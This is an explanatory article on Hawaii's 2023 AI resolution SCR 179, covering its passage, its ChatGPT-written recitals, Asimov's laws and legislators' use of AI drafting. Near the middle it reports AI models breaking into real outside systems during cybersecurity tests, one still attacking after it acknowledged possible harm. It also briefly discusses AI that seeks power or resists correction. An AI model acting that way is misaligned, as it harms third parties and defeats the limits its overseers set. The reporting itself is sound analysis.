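# Chris Lee and Hawaii's 2023 Resolution on the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence

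## The resolution and how it passed

On 28 April 2023, the Hawaii Legislature adopted Senate Concurrent Resolution 179 (SCR 179), a formal statement urging the United States Congress to begin discussing the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The resolution created no law, program or regulator. Chris Lee, a Democratic state senator, introduced it on 10 March. It passed through four committees and both chambers in seven weeks, and no member is on record as voting against it. Unusually, AI software wrote the clauses that describe the dangers of AI, and the text discloses this.

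### What a concurrent resolution can do

A concurrent resolution is a formal statement that both chambers of a legislature adopt and that does not have the force of law. Legislators use one to put an opinion on record or make a request. A state legislature has no power to direct Congress in any case. The governor plays no part in the process. After final adoption, the Hawaii State Legislature's *SCR179 Status Feed* (2023), the official log of each step, lists only two notices to the House and the sending of certified copies.

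The Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Resolutions Adopted by the Hawaii State Legislature* (2023) lists 47 Senate concurrent resolutions that passed both chambers that year. One made March Hawaii Kidney Awareness Month, another asked the state auditor to assess a proposed insurance mandate, and a third urged the US Supreme Court to adopt an ethics code. The numbering runs to at least 227, so roughly four in five failed. Adoption was not automatic, even if it is easy for a legislator to vote for a resolution.

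Senator Kim acknowledged the modest standing of resolutions on 5 April 2023 while asking colleagues to back one on feral chickens. "They're not even bills," Kim said, according to the Hawaii State Senate's *Senate Journal* (2023), adding that the resolution mattered because many bills on the subject had died in committee.

A resolution's recitals, which begin with "whereas", give the reasons for it. Its resolved clauses, which begin with "be it resolved", contain what the legislature declares or asks for. The final text of SCR 179, the Hawaii State Senate's *Urging Congress to Begin a Discussion Considering the Benefits and Risks* (2023), has six of each, and AI software wrote all six recitals. Hawaii's requests to Congress are in the resolved clauses, since a recital can mention a remedy without requesting it. For example, the last recital mentions developing standards and regulations for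 AI, but in the first resolved clause the legislature asks Congress only to begin a discussion.

### Chris Lee

Lee was born in Honolulu in 1981, won a seat in the Hawaii House of Representatives in 2008 and moved to the state Senate in 2020. Much of Lee's legislative work has concerned energy and climate, including a 2015 law that requires Hawaii's utilities to sell only renewable energy by 2045. In an earlier effort on technology, Lee and Representative Sean Quinlan objected in 2017 to "loot boxes", the randomized purchases in video games, arguing that they encourage minors to gamble.

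Lee was the only senator to introduce SCR 179. In 2023 Lee was also vice-chair of the Senate Committee on Labor and Technology, according to the vote sheet in the Hawaii State Senate's *SCR179 SSCR1688* (2023). That committee was one of the first two to consider the resolution, so Lee voted on it there. The Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau also credits Lee with successful resolutions that session on Wi-Fi in public parks, liability insurance for helicopter operators and a Hawaii-Taiwan friendship task force.

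### Seven weeks in the Legislature

The main steps, as the Hawaii State Legislature logged them, were these:

| Date in 2023 | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Senate | Lee offers SCR 179 |
| 31 March | Senate Committee on Public Safety and Intergovernmental and Military Affairs | Approves, 5–0 |
| 31 March | Senate Committee on Labor and Technology | Approves, 3–0, two members excused |
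| 5 April | Full Senate | Adopts and sends to the House |
| 13 April | House Committee on Higher Education & Technology | Approves, 9–0, two members excused |
| 19 April | House Committee on Finance | Approves with an amendment, 12–0, four members excused |
| 24 April | Full House | Adopts as amended, none opposed |
| 25 April | Senate | Disagrees with the House amendment |
| 27 April | Senate | Reconsiders and agrees |
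| 28 April | Senate | Adopts in final form |
| 22 May | Senate | Sends certified copies |

A companion measure with nearly the same text, Senate Resolution 123 (SR 123), went through the Senate at the same time. Because it was a resolution of the Senate alone, it did not need to go to the House. The two Senate committees approved it on 31 March by the same counts, 5–0 and 3–0, according to *Votes* (2023), a page from the state legislation tracker LegiScan. The full Senate adopted it on 5 April, immediately after SCR 179.

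Filing a pair like this lets the Senate's own resolution stand even if the House does not adopt the concurrent one. On the same day, the Senate also adopted SCR 84, which asked the state's chief information officer to review whether departments had up-to-date protection against cyberattacks, along with its companion, SR 75. SCR 84 does not appear among the measures that both chambers adopted by the end of the session, but the Senate's request in SR 75 still stood. If the House had not adopted SCR 179, Hawaii would still have had the Senate's statement on AI in SR 123.

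The Senate committees received testimony from only one individual, who supported the measure in a written statement on SR 123 (2023) submitted three days before the hearing. The title of Lee's resolution urges Congress to begin a discussion of AI, but the witness wrote that this discussion had already been going on for ten years and that Congress was behind on the risks. The testimony mentions deep fakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video), chatbots and, above all, privacy and the sources of the data that AI systems use. The witness warned that without fast action, AI would become another tool built on the exploitation of citizens, who would be powerless against the technology companies controlling it.

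The House Committee on Higher Education & Technology also heard from one supporter, according to the Hawaii House of Representatives' *SCR179 HSCR2169* (2023). The committee did not name the witness, who may have been the same person. Neither chamber's committee reports mention testimony from a company, a university, a state agency or an advocacy group.

The unanimous votes do not by themselves establish that support was bipartisan, because the Legislature's vote records give members' names without their parties. LegiScan's *HI SCR179* (2023) carries the label "Partisan Bill (Democrat 1-0)", but the label refers to sponsors, not votes, and Lee was the only sponsor.

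Senator Brenton Awa, who habitually dissented, voted for SCR 179 in committee on 31 March. Five days later, on the Senate floor, Awa voted against a string of other resolutions, including requests for free menstrual products in state buildings and for a study of a multistate nursing license. Awa plainly thought resolutions were worth opposing, and the journal records no vote from Awa against SCR 179. That makes the lack of opposition slightly more informative, though a senator might still approve a request for a discussion without caring much about AI.

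On 5 April, Senator Glenn Wakai moved adoption, Senator Lynn DeCoite seconded, and the motion carried. The Hawaii State Senate's journal for that day contains no remarks on either AI resolution, from Lee or anyone else, and no vote count for them. All senators had answered the roll at the start of the sitting. Senator Kurt Fevella argued for a different resolution on Hawaiian home lands, and Kim argued for one on feral chickens.

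### The House amendment and the Senate's change of mind

The House changed SCR 179 once. In its report, the Finance Committee of the Hawaii House of Representatives (2023) described the change as "a technical, nonsubstantive amendment for clarity" and did not say which words changed. Because of this amendment, the final version is labeled "H.D. 1", for House Draft 1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2023) lists only two versions of the measure, Lee's original and the amended one.

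The House amendment likely corrected a typo that remains in the companion resolution, SR 123. In SR 123, which the Hawaii State Senate (2023) adopted without amendment, the third resolved clause reads "through evaluation of potential checks on AI technology is needed". The final SCR 179 has "thorough evaluation" instead. The two texts otherwise differ only in the phrases that distinguish a concurrent resolution from a one-chamber resolution. If Lee's original SCR 179 contained the same typo, the House may have changed only that word. This is an inference from SR 123, since the committee never specified its edit, but it fits the description "technical" and "nonsubstantive" well.

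On 25 April, the day after the House vote, the Senate formally disagreed with the amendment. This seems odd because the change was so small. Two days later, the Senate reconsidered, agreed to the amendment, and scheduled the final vote for 28 April. The official log does not include a reason for either decision.

The Senate's disagreement was most plausibly routine. On 5 April, 33 Senate bills came back from the House with amendments. The Senate disagreed with the changes to all of them, using the same wording each time, and asked for a conference to negotiate. Resolutions may follow a somewhat different path from bills, but disagreement seems to have been the Senate's standard first response to any House edit. The log shows no sign of a quarrel over AI. It has no entry for a conference on SCR 179, and the Senate accepted the House version as it stood. The session also ended on 4 May, which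 left little time for a dispute.

### Who received it

Under the last resolved clause, the Legislature would send certified copies to the president pro tempore, majority leader and minority leader of the US Senate; the speaker and minority leader of the US House of Representatives; and Hawaii's congressional delegation. The list omits the House majority leader for no stated reason.

The Legislature also did not direct a copy to the president or any federal agency, although another clause urges "national leaders" to evaluate the use of AI in law enforcement and military technologies. The Justice and Defense Departments would be the obvious bodies to do this. The recipients fit the first resolved clause, which is addressed to Congress, better than the rest.

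The Legislature also set no deadline and did not ask Congress to report back. It did include such requests in some resolutions directed at state bodies. That same session, for example, it asked Hawaii's labor department to report proposed changes to the workers' compensation law before the 2024 session. The last entry in the official log for SCR 179 shows that copies of the resolution were sent on 22 May 2023.

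## What the resolution says about danger, and what it asks for

The copies sent to Washington open with six recitals. The first and last are general, and the other four each cover one danger: job loss, bias, privacy and security (treated as one), and unintended consequences. The Legislature's requests, which follow the recitals, only partly match these dangers.

### The four dangers

The first recital in the Hawaii State Senate's final text is about AI's potential to "revolutionize" life and work. Machines are becoming "smarter and more autonomous", which brings new services. The line "with great power comes great responsibility", best known from Spider-Man, introduces the dangers.

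The resolution lists job loss first and calls it "one of the most significant dangers of AI". It warns that increasingly capable machines could replace workers in many industries, which could cause mass unemployment and economic upheaval. This recital is the only place where the text reports disagreement among experts. Some argue that AI will create new jobs to replace the old ones, while others fear that the transition will be too sudden. On the second view, the speed of the transition matters a great deal, because an economy that could absorb a given number of lost jobs over forty years might not be able to absorb them in five. The recital gives no figures or dates and names no industries, so a member of Congress could not learn from it which workers were most exposed.

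The third recital concerns bias and discrimination. Machine learning algorithms, which find patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules, are "only as good as the data" that developers train them on. If the data contain biases or stereotypes, the system will replicate them in its decisions. The recital's example is a hiring algorithm that learns from records of past discrimination and automatically rejects applicants from the same groups. The recital does not explain how this happens. If an employer rarely hired people from one neighborhood, the records contain few successful applicants from there, and the algorithm may come to treat the address as a reason to reject a candidate.

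The House Committee on Higher Education & Technology was less clear on this point. Its report, the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2169* (2023), restated the four dangers but attributed bias to "programming decisions". That phrase could include choosing the training data, but the hiring algorithm could discriminate even if its code had no faults, because the discrimination is in the records. The recital explains bias better, although "will replicate" is too strong, since developers can test for bias and correct some of it.

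The fourth recital combines two different problems under privacy and security. One is that organizations collect and analyze more personal data, which someone could leak or misuse for identity theft or blackmail. The other is that malicious actors could hack or manipulate AI systems, "leading to potentially catastrophic outcomes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". The recital does not mention the more direct possibility that attackers use AI to break into ordinary computers.

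The last danger the resolution describes is the risk of unintended consequences, which it calls "perhaps the most significant danger". As machines become more powerful and autonomous, people find it harder to predict how they will behave in complex situations, and AI systems could make harmful decisions that nobody intended. The resolution's examples are "causing accidents or initiating conflicts", both less developed than its example of the hiring algorithm. It does not specify what sort of system might start a conflict, or between whom.

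The two superlatives are compatible, since the most significant danger is also one of the most significant. But neither is based on a measure such as the number of people harmed or the likelihood of harm, and the House committee dropped both superlatives when it listed the dangers, so they are weak evidence of what legislators cared about most. The Legislature also made no request about jobs.

### How far the text deals with catastrophic risk

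Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or greater, up to human extinction. The dangers in the resolution reach the lower end of that range. The word "catastrophic" appears once, in the line about cyberattacks on infrastructure. A long failure of a national power grid would certainly qualify, and mass unemployment might. "Initiating conflicts" could mean anything from a border skirmish to a nuclear war.

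The resolution does not mention the most severe dangers, including extinction and people permanently losing control of AI. It also does not mention engineered pandemics or AI that is more intelligent than people (in the first recital, "smarter" compares machines with earlier machines), and it gives no timescale for any danger.

Warnings of that kind were circulating by the time the Legislature voted. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asks, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It also asks whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories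 wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Both the letter and the Hawaii text mention job loss, but even the letter does not use the word "extinction" in its main text.

Lee introduced SCR 179 twelve days before the date on the letter. The companion resolution, SR 123, which the Hawaii State Senate stamped on 10 March and never amended, has the same six recitals, so the wording on danger almost certainly predates the letter. Legislators had time to respond to the letter. The Senate committees voted nine days after its date, and the House amended SCR 179 in April, but only in the technical way already described. The lack of substantive changes does not show that anyone considered the letter and rejected it, since rewriting a resolution that nobody opposed would have taken effort for little obvious gain.

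The other famous warning of 2023 came too late to influence the resolution. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, 32 days after final adoption. The one-sentence statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Hawaii recitals are fuller in one respect, since they give at least a rough mechanism for each danger, while the statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction.

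Six years before Hawaii's resolution, the European Parliament passed its own, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). One recital recognizes a possibility that in the long term "AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The document also calls for people to have control over intelligent machines at all times.

Hawaii's resolution explains "unintended consequences" as behavior that people cannot predict. That explanation does not fit loss of control, although a generous reader might stretch the phrase itself to cover it. An AI system can pursue a goal its makers did not intend and still be predictable. For example, a system running a reservoir for a utility would be unpredictable if it sometimes opened the gates for no reason during an unusual storm. But if the utility had trained it to maximize electricity sales, and it therefore kept the water dangerously high every winter, its behavior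 would be easy to predict and the fault would be in the goal. A very capable system with the wrong goal might also try to gain power or stop people from correcting it, because either could help it reach that goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this distinction into a measurement. They generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes:

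error = bias² + variance

They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. If bias² contributes 2 units and variance contributes 8, incoherence is 0.8, and most of the error comes from inconsistency. Across the models they tested, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones.

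Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives some support to the recital's emphasis on unpredictability. But incoherence is only a share of errors and does not measure the harm each one does. A rare system that worked competently towards the wrong goal could do more damage than many erratic ones. The remedies also differ, because running a model several times and combining the answers reduces variance but does not correct a consistent bias.

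By late 2026, there was real evidence on two subjects of the recitals, cyberattacks on infrastructure and harmful decisions by AI systems. In the cyberattacks, criminals and other attackers were using AI as a tool, the possibility that the fourth recital leaves out. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning of 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the FBI's term for AI under an executive order. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It judged the models reckless but found no evidence that they had goals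 beyond the assigned task.

Those four incidents do not fit neatly on either side of the distinction. The models were persistent, often over many hours, so "unpredictable" is an incomplete description, but they were pursuing a goal that people had set.

### What the Legislature asked for

Four of the six resolved clauses contain a request about AI policy. Of the other two, one discloses that software wrote the recitals and one gives the instruction to send copies of the resolution.

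The first request is for Congress to "begin a discussion" of the benefits and risks of AI. The Legislature did not specify a hearing, a commission or a bill, so almost any debate on the subject would satisfy the request.

The second is for a "thorough evaluation of potential checks on AI technology". The stated reason is that older ways of curbing "overreach by technological software" are quickly becoming obsolete. The Legislature did not identify these older methods, explain what it meant by overreach, or say who should do the evaluation.

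In the third clause, the Legislature urged national leaders to evaluate the use of AI in "public sector identification technologies", such as those that law enforcement deploys. Facial recognition is the obvious example. The clause ends with the words "and in military technologies", which could mean that the evaluation covers only systems that identify people, whether the police or the armed forces use them, or that it covers military AI in general, including systems for navigation or logistics. The first reading is more natural because "such as" introduces examples of identification technology, but the wording allows both.

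The fourth request is for someone, again unnamed, to consider "easy to understand, universal safety guidelines". The resolution suggests modeling them on "Isaac Asimov's three rules of robotics or other guidelines" that would limit AI's involvement in the use of force.

None of the recitals mentions the police, identification technology or weapons, though the remark about initiating conflicts comes close. The resolution doesn't connect the dangers it describes to what it asks for. A reader can, since a biased facial recognition system could lead to wrongful arrests and collecting faces in bulk is a privacy problem.

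The last recital lists standards and regulations, which the Legislature left out of its requests, along with transparency, accountability and research on the social and ethical implications of AI. The two Senate committees endorsed all of these remedies, including regulation, in the Hawaii Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1688* (2023) and called such steps "essential." The House technology committee was more modest, finding that it would be "prudent" for Congress to begin an analysis of AI and its use in the public sector.

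The pause letter, published in the spring of 2023, made much more specific requests than Hawaii's resolution. It called for new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research. Hawaii's text has no equivalent of that last request. Its research is on social and ethical implications, which probably would not include work on how to make an AI system reliably do what its developers intend.

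The vagueness probably made the resolution easier to pass. Legislators could support a discussion without first agreeing on which risks were serious or what the government should do about them. But the vagueness also left Congress with little guidance on where to start.

### Asimov's laws and the use of force

The reference to Asimov is the most concrete suggestion in the requests. Isaac Asimov was an American science fiction writer who set out three laws for the robots in his stories, first stating them together in "Runaround" in 1942. In substance they are:

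1. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first or second law.

Each law gives way to the ones above it, which makes the laws a poor fit for a clause about *limiting* AI in the use of force. If an officer ordered an AI-controlled armed drone to fire on an enemy soldier, the first law would forbid it because firing would injure a human being. The second law requires obedience only where the first permits it, so the drone would have to refuse, even if the officer had reviewed the target, a court had approved the strike or the soldier was about to attack. The drone could never fire on anyone, so an AI weapon for use against people would be pointless.

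The first law also covers harm through inaction. If the drone detected its own side about to shoot the enemy soldier, it would have to try to protect the soldier. If the soldier were about to kill a civilian and only a shot could prevent it, the drone would break the law whether or not it fired.

To set a limit instead, Congress could require a person to approve every strike, for example, or allow AI weapons to fire only at missiles and uncrewed aircraft. Either rule would leave AI some part in the use of force, as the word "limit" implies. An article on Robohub uses military drones as a case where Asimov's laws "fail to apply clearly", since people direct these machines to kill other people. In the simple case of an order to fire on someone, the first law seems clearly to require the drone to refuse, but no military could accept that and keep the weapon.

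A more general objection, familiar well before 2023, is that the laws are fiction and nobody can apply them as written. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, complained that they always seem to come up in discussions of robots and ethics. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, called the laws "fictional devices" that "simply don't work in practice". A robot cannot know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, and it cannot obey every order when even people are confused about what instructions mean. In Asimov's own stories, the laws have loopholes. Their most important point was that laws should bind the people who design and use robots, because a robot is a tool and cannot be responsible for anything.

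In 2017 the European Parliament said that Asimov's laws must apply to the designers, producers and operators of robots because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". This is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction about weapons, since a manufacturer who may not build anything that injures people may not build an armed drone.

Part of the objection is out of date. Boden and colleagues drafted their principles in 2010, when a machine that could interpret an ordinary English sentence was a distant prospect. Current models can read Asimov's first law and discuss how it applies to a given case, but understanding the law does not guarantee that they would follow it. When Anthropic replayed the most serious of its incidents with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence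 was unambiguous.

In the resolution's defense, its wording does not propose enacting Asimov's laws. The clause has "such as" before them and "or other guidelines" after them, and it asks only that someone consider such guidelines. The laws work well as an example of short, memorable guidelines that a non-specialist could understand.

Asimov's laws are a worse example of a limit on force, which is the one purpose the clause specifies. Boden and colleagues had already published a rule that fits that purpose better, under which designers should not make robots "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", except in the interests of national security. It is nearly as short as Asimov's first law and applies to people instead of machines. But its exception is so broad that the rule would do little to restrain the military technologies that the Legislature wanted national leaders to evaluate.

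## What drafting by ChatGPT was meant to show

The second resolved clause of SCR 179 states that "artificial intelligence software generated all of the above whereas clauses" in "a matter of seconds". In the Hawaii State Senate's final text, the clause also gives the prompt, "write an essay explaining the potential dangers of artificial intelligence". It concludes that knowing this "should alert policymakers to the power and potential dangers of these technologies", so the drafting was part of the argument for congressional attention.

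### Two accounts of the drafting

Stateline's *What is artificial intelligence?*, a news article of 5 October 2023, gives a different account. It reports that Lee asked ChatGPT for a piece of legislation on the potential benefits and drawbacks of AI, received a resolution within moments, and pasted in the entire text "without changing a word". The two accounts differ on the prompt and on how much ChatGPT wrote. The official text credits it with the six recitals, while Stateline credits it with the whole resolution.

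The official account is more likely to be right. It quotes the prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and it appeared in the companion resolution that Lee filed on 10 March, seven months before the article. The recitals also read like an essay, with an introduction, four paragraphs on dangers and a conclusion, each three or four full sentences long. When US Representative Ted Lieu asked ChatGPT for a resolution that January, it wrote recitals of one sentence each, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). If Lee had asked for legislation, the result would probably have looked more like Lieu's. Someone could turn an essay into recitals just by adding "whereas" before each paragraph and "and" after it, although even that changes the text slightly.

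Stateline's reporter summarized the prompt rather than quoting Lee, and the summary's phrase "benefits and drawbacks" resembles "benefits and risks" in the resolution's title. The reporter may have inferred the prompt from the title. Lee may also have used a second prompt that the resolution does not mention.

Nobody has established who wrote the resolved clauses. ChatGPT could not have written the disclosure clause in response to the essay prompt, because the clause quotes that prompt and reports how long the software took to answer it. The typo "through evaluation" in the Hawaii State Senate's companion resolution also suggests that a person typed the text, since chatbots rarely make such errors. Lee or an aide is the obvious candidate, but someone could also have prompted ChatGPT a second time and edited the result by hand.

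The resolution refers only to "artificial intelligence software", which Stateline identified as ChatGPT. Lee does not seem to have published the conversation, and it is unclear whether the recitals were ChatGPT's first answer or the best of several. "A matter of seconds" covers only the time the software took to write, not any time people spent choosing or checking the result.

### Lee's explanation

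Lee told Stateline that having ChatGPT draft the resolution was "making a statement". He said using AI to write "a whole law" was "perhaps the single biggest thing we could do to demonstrate" the good and the bad of the technology.

This overstates what the software did. A resolution is not a law, and according to the official account ChatGPT wrote only the recitals, which make no requests. A mistake in a recital about job losses has no legal effect. Someone who drafts a law has to define its terms, fit it to existing statutes, and decide who will enforce it and from what date, and a mistake in any of these can change what people are legally allowed to do.

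Taken together, the disclosure clause and Lee's explanation suggest this argument:

1. A chatbot wrote passable legislative prose in seconds.
2. Lawmakers accepted it.
3. The technology is therefore powerful enough to need their attention.

The clause relies only on the first step, because Lee filed the resolution before anyone had voted on it. Legislators supplied the second step when they adopted it.

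The first step is true, but the task was easy. The recitals are grammatical and well organized. They are also so general that writing them required no research, and none mentions Hawaii, so any state could have used the same six paragraphs.

Fluent prose shows that ChatGPT can write, but not that the dangers it describes are real. In Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), David Broniatowski, who studies AI at George Washington University, explained that the software predicts what text should come next, and said that it would tell users "things that just aren't true" without being able to tell the difference. Most of the concerns in the recitals are reasonable, but the evidence for them has to come from other sources, such as studies of hiring algorithms or records of cyberattacks.

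The list of dangers is weak evidence of Lee's own priorities. He asked for dangers and thought the answer good enough to file, but ChatGPT supplied the specific items. If he had asked for an essay on the benefits of AI, ChatGPT would presumably have written equally fluent paragraphs about medicine and productivity, and the demonstration would have worked just as well.

The resolved clauses, which address policing and military AI, are probably a better guide to what worried Lee, if Lee wrote them. The requests match the dangers poorly, which would make sense if the resolution had two authors and one was a chatbot that had not seen the requests.

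A defender of the resolution could reply that the drafting was meant to show what ChatGPT can do, not that the dangers are real because ChatGPT listed them. The point of the disclosure clause is that policymakers should take note of software that can write such a list in seconds, and a list full of errors would have shown the same speed and fluency.

I find no flaw in that reply as a defense of the clause.

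It works less well for the recitals, because recitals give a legislature's reasons. When both chambers adopted them, Hawaii asserted in its own name that AI could cause mass unemployment. The text does not present this claim as a sample of machine writing that legislators need not believe.

The third step depends on which danger the demonstration is evidence of. Fast, competent drafting is some evidence of job loss, at least among people who write for a living. It is hardly evidence of hacked power grids or accidental wars. It is most relevant to a danger the recitals leave out, that people can produce machine-written text in bulk and pass it off as human work. Still, Lee was only asking Congress to begin a discussion, and the demonstration was enough to justify that.

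### How the committees reused the software's words

The votes are weak evidence for the second step, since a member could support a request to Congress without reading the recitals. The committee reports are stronger evidence because in both the Hawaii Senate and House reports, the committees present phrases from the recitals as their own findings.

| Text of SCR 179 | Committee report |
|---|---|
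| AI "poses several potential dangers that must be taken seriously" | Senate: identical |
| "investing in research on the social and ethical implications of AI" | Senate: identical, as are the next 27 words |
| "revolutionize the way we live, work, and interact with each other" | House: the same, with "individuals" for "we" |
| "machines are becoming smarter and more autonomous" | House: identical |
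| AI trained on biased data "will replicate those biases in its decisions" | House: bias "being perpetuated based on programming decisions" |
| Knowledge of the drafting "should alert policymakers to the power and potential dangers" of AI | Senate: "This measure will alert policymakers" to the same things |

The Senate report contains the longest match, 38 consecutive words on research, regulation and transparency. The House report follows the recitals more loosely, and its less accurate line on bias shows that someone reworded the passage.

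Only the last row of the table draws on a resolved clause. According to the resolution, knowing that software wrote the recitals should alert policymakers. The Senate committees kept the warning, but neither of their reports mentions the AI drafting that was the reason for it. A senator who read only the committee report would not have learned that software had written much of the finding. Olderr (2023), the witness who supported the companion resolution in writing, did not mention the drafting either.

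The reuse of the resolution's wording in the committee reports may have been routine, since whoever prepares a report has an obvious reason to draw on the measure's text, whatever its origin. If so, the reports show that machine-written claims could become official findings through ordinary procedure, but not that the claims persuaded anyone.

At least one legislator did engage with ChatGPT directly. On 24 April, Representative Gene Ward called the resolution "prescient" on the House floor and asked to insert ChatGPT's comments on it into the record. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *2023 House Journal* (2023) prints four paragraphs of these comments, which Ward described as "insightful". They call SCR 179 "an important contribution" to conversations about AI policy but do not mention the police, weapons or the AI drafting. ChatGPT could have written nearly all of them from the resolution's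 title alone.

Ward treated the software as a commentator whose opinion was worth having, not just as a tool that could write. A similar use of AI caused a backlash in South Korea in October 2026, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung had cited Google's Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings, and opposition politicians objected that AI answers should not guide government decisions.

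### Lieu's resolution and Finegold's bill

Lee was not the first legislator to make a point this way. On 26 January 2023, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.Res. 66 in the US House. The ChatGPT prompt began "You are Congressman Ted Lieu" and asked for "a comprehensive congressional resolution generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". ChatGPT wrote both the recitals and the resolved clause, so Stateline's description of Lee's method fits Lieu's measure better. Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023) reported that Representative Jake Auchincloss used ChatGPT for a speech the same week.

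Lieu's resolution, written from a different prompt, begins with a recital about productivity, health care and solving the world's problems, and it refers to risks without naming any specific disaster. This supports the suspicion that Hawaii's list of dangers came largely from the word "dangers" in its prompt.

The text of H.Res. 66 does not mention ChatGPT, and the heading of the official version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), records only that Lieu submitted it. Lieu disclosed ChatGPT's role in a press release. He told Spectrum News that the resolution "looks like any other resolution" and gave the prompt as an example of how deceptive AI can be, but readers had to see the press release for that demonstration to work. Hawaii's resolution contains its own disclosure, so anyone in Washington who received a copy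 could have typed in the prompt and compared the results.

The title of SB 31, a bill by Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold, begins "An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT". LexisNexis reported in March 2023 that the bill would require companies running models like ChatGPT to disclose how they designed them, assess their risks regularly, and watermark the text they generate to deter plagiarism. These would be legal duties, so SB 31 was closer than SCR 179 to the "whole law" that Lee described. The title doesn't specify whether ChatGPT wrote a first draft, made a few suggestions, or did something in between.

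### AI drafting of laws in 2026

Legislators soon began using AI for ordinary drafting as well as for demonstrations. NPR lists several who disclosed doing so, including Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona Republican who used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. Companies now also sell specialized tools, such as a FiscalNote product that helps draft bills and forecasts whether they will pass.

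In Congress, drafting bills with AI has created work for the lawyers who check them. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Politico's reporting on the House Office of Legislative Counsel, which turns members' ideas into legal text. Four congressional staffers told Politico that AI use was becoming routine. A person who had advised the office, speaking anonymously, estimated that its lawyers spent longer fixing AI drafts than they would have spent writing the bills themselves. The office was already busy. It prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and had 78 attorneys in the first session of the next Congress.

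This complicates the claim about "a matter of seconds". A chatbot can save the person who requests a draft a lot of time, but reviewing the draft can take longer than the time saved. Hawaii's recitals avoided most of that review because they had no legal effect, so a lawyer did not have to fix careless phrases in them.

In California, Assembly member Maggy Krell, a Democrat, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in creating it. The proposal is narrower than the outright ban on AI drafting suggested by the headline of NPR's report. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber and then voter approval.

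Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced human judgment. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule must be precise about what it forbids and to whom. SCR 179 is a Hawaii resolution, not a California law, but it shows the difficulty. A person chose the topic and the prompt, ChatGPT selected the dangers and wrote every sentence about them, and legislators voted on the result. Human authorship is also a difficult standard to apply because, legal experts told NPR, legislators often adopt text from staff or lobbyists with few changes.

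Calo also worried that legislators who depend on AI might never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania feared they might stop thinking problems through, but thought AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking.

Krell's proposal could also discourage legislators from disclosing their use of AI, because the admission could help someone overturn their law. Lee voluntarily disclosed the prompt and how much of the text the software wrote, but doing so posed no risk to the resolution.

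## Lee's remarks, the press coverage and the role of states

SCR 179 received little press coverage. Two Hawaii outlets mentioned it during the spring session, and two national news services, the Associated Press (AP) and Stateline, interviewed Lee later that year. Most of his known remarks on regulating AI come from those interviews. He told AP that he also wanted a state law.

### How reporters described the resolution

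Fukumoto (2023), a former state representative, surveyed the session's resolutions in an April column for the Honolulu news site Civil Beat and called the one on AI "perhaps most interesting of all". On 4 May, the last day of the session, Big Island Now's *32nd Hawaiʻi State Legislature ends today; bills, resolutions that made it through* (2023) included the AI resolution in a long list of measures. The article quoted two sentences from the first recital, then the clause disclosing that software had written them.

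In an AP story of 5 August, *Local governments are using A.I. to send kids to magnet school*, Haigh (2023) reported that state lawmakers were often dealing with their own governments' use of AI before restricting companies. Haigh gave Hawaii as an example of a state that had not yet tackled the issue and mentioned the resolution in one sentence. Stateline's story of 5 October was about the difficulty of defining AI and opened with Lee and ChatGPT. Fortune reprinted Haigh's story, and The Daily Iberian reprinted Stateline's under a headline for Louisiana readers, *Louisiana approved a resolution defining AI* (2023).

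The two national stories covered different parts of the resolution. Haigh mentioned the use of force but not ChatGPT. Stateline described the drafting and left out the requests about policing, weapons and safety guidelines. Fukumoto covered both the drafting and Asimov's laws in one paragraph.

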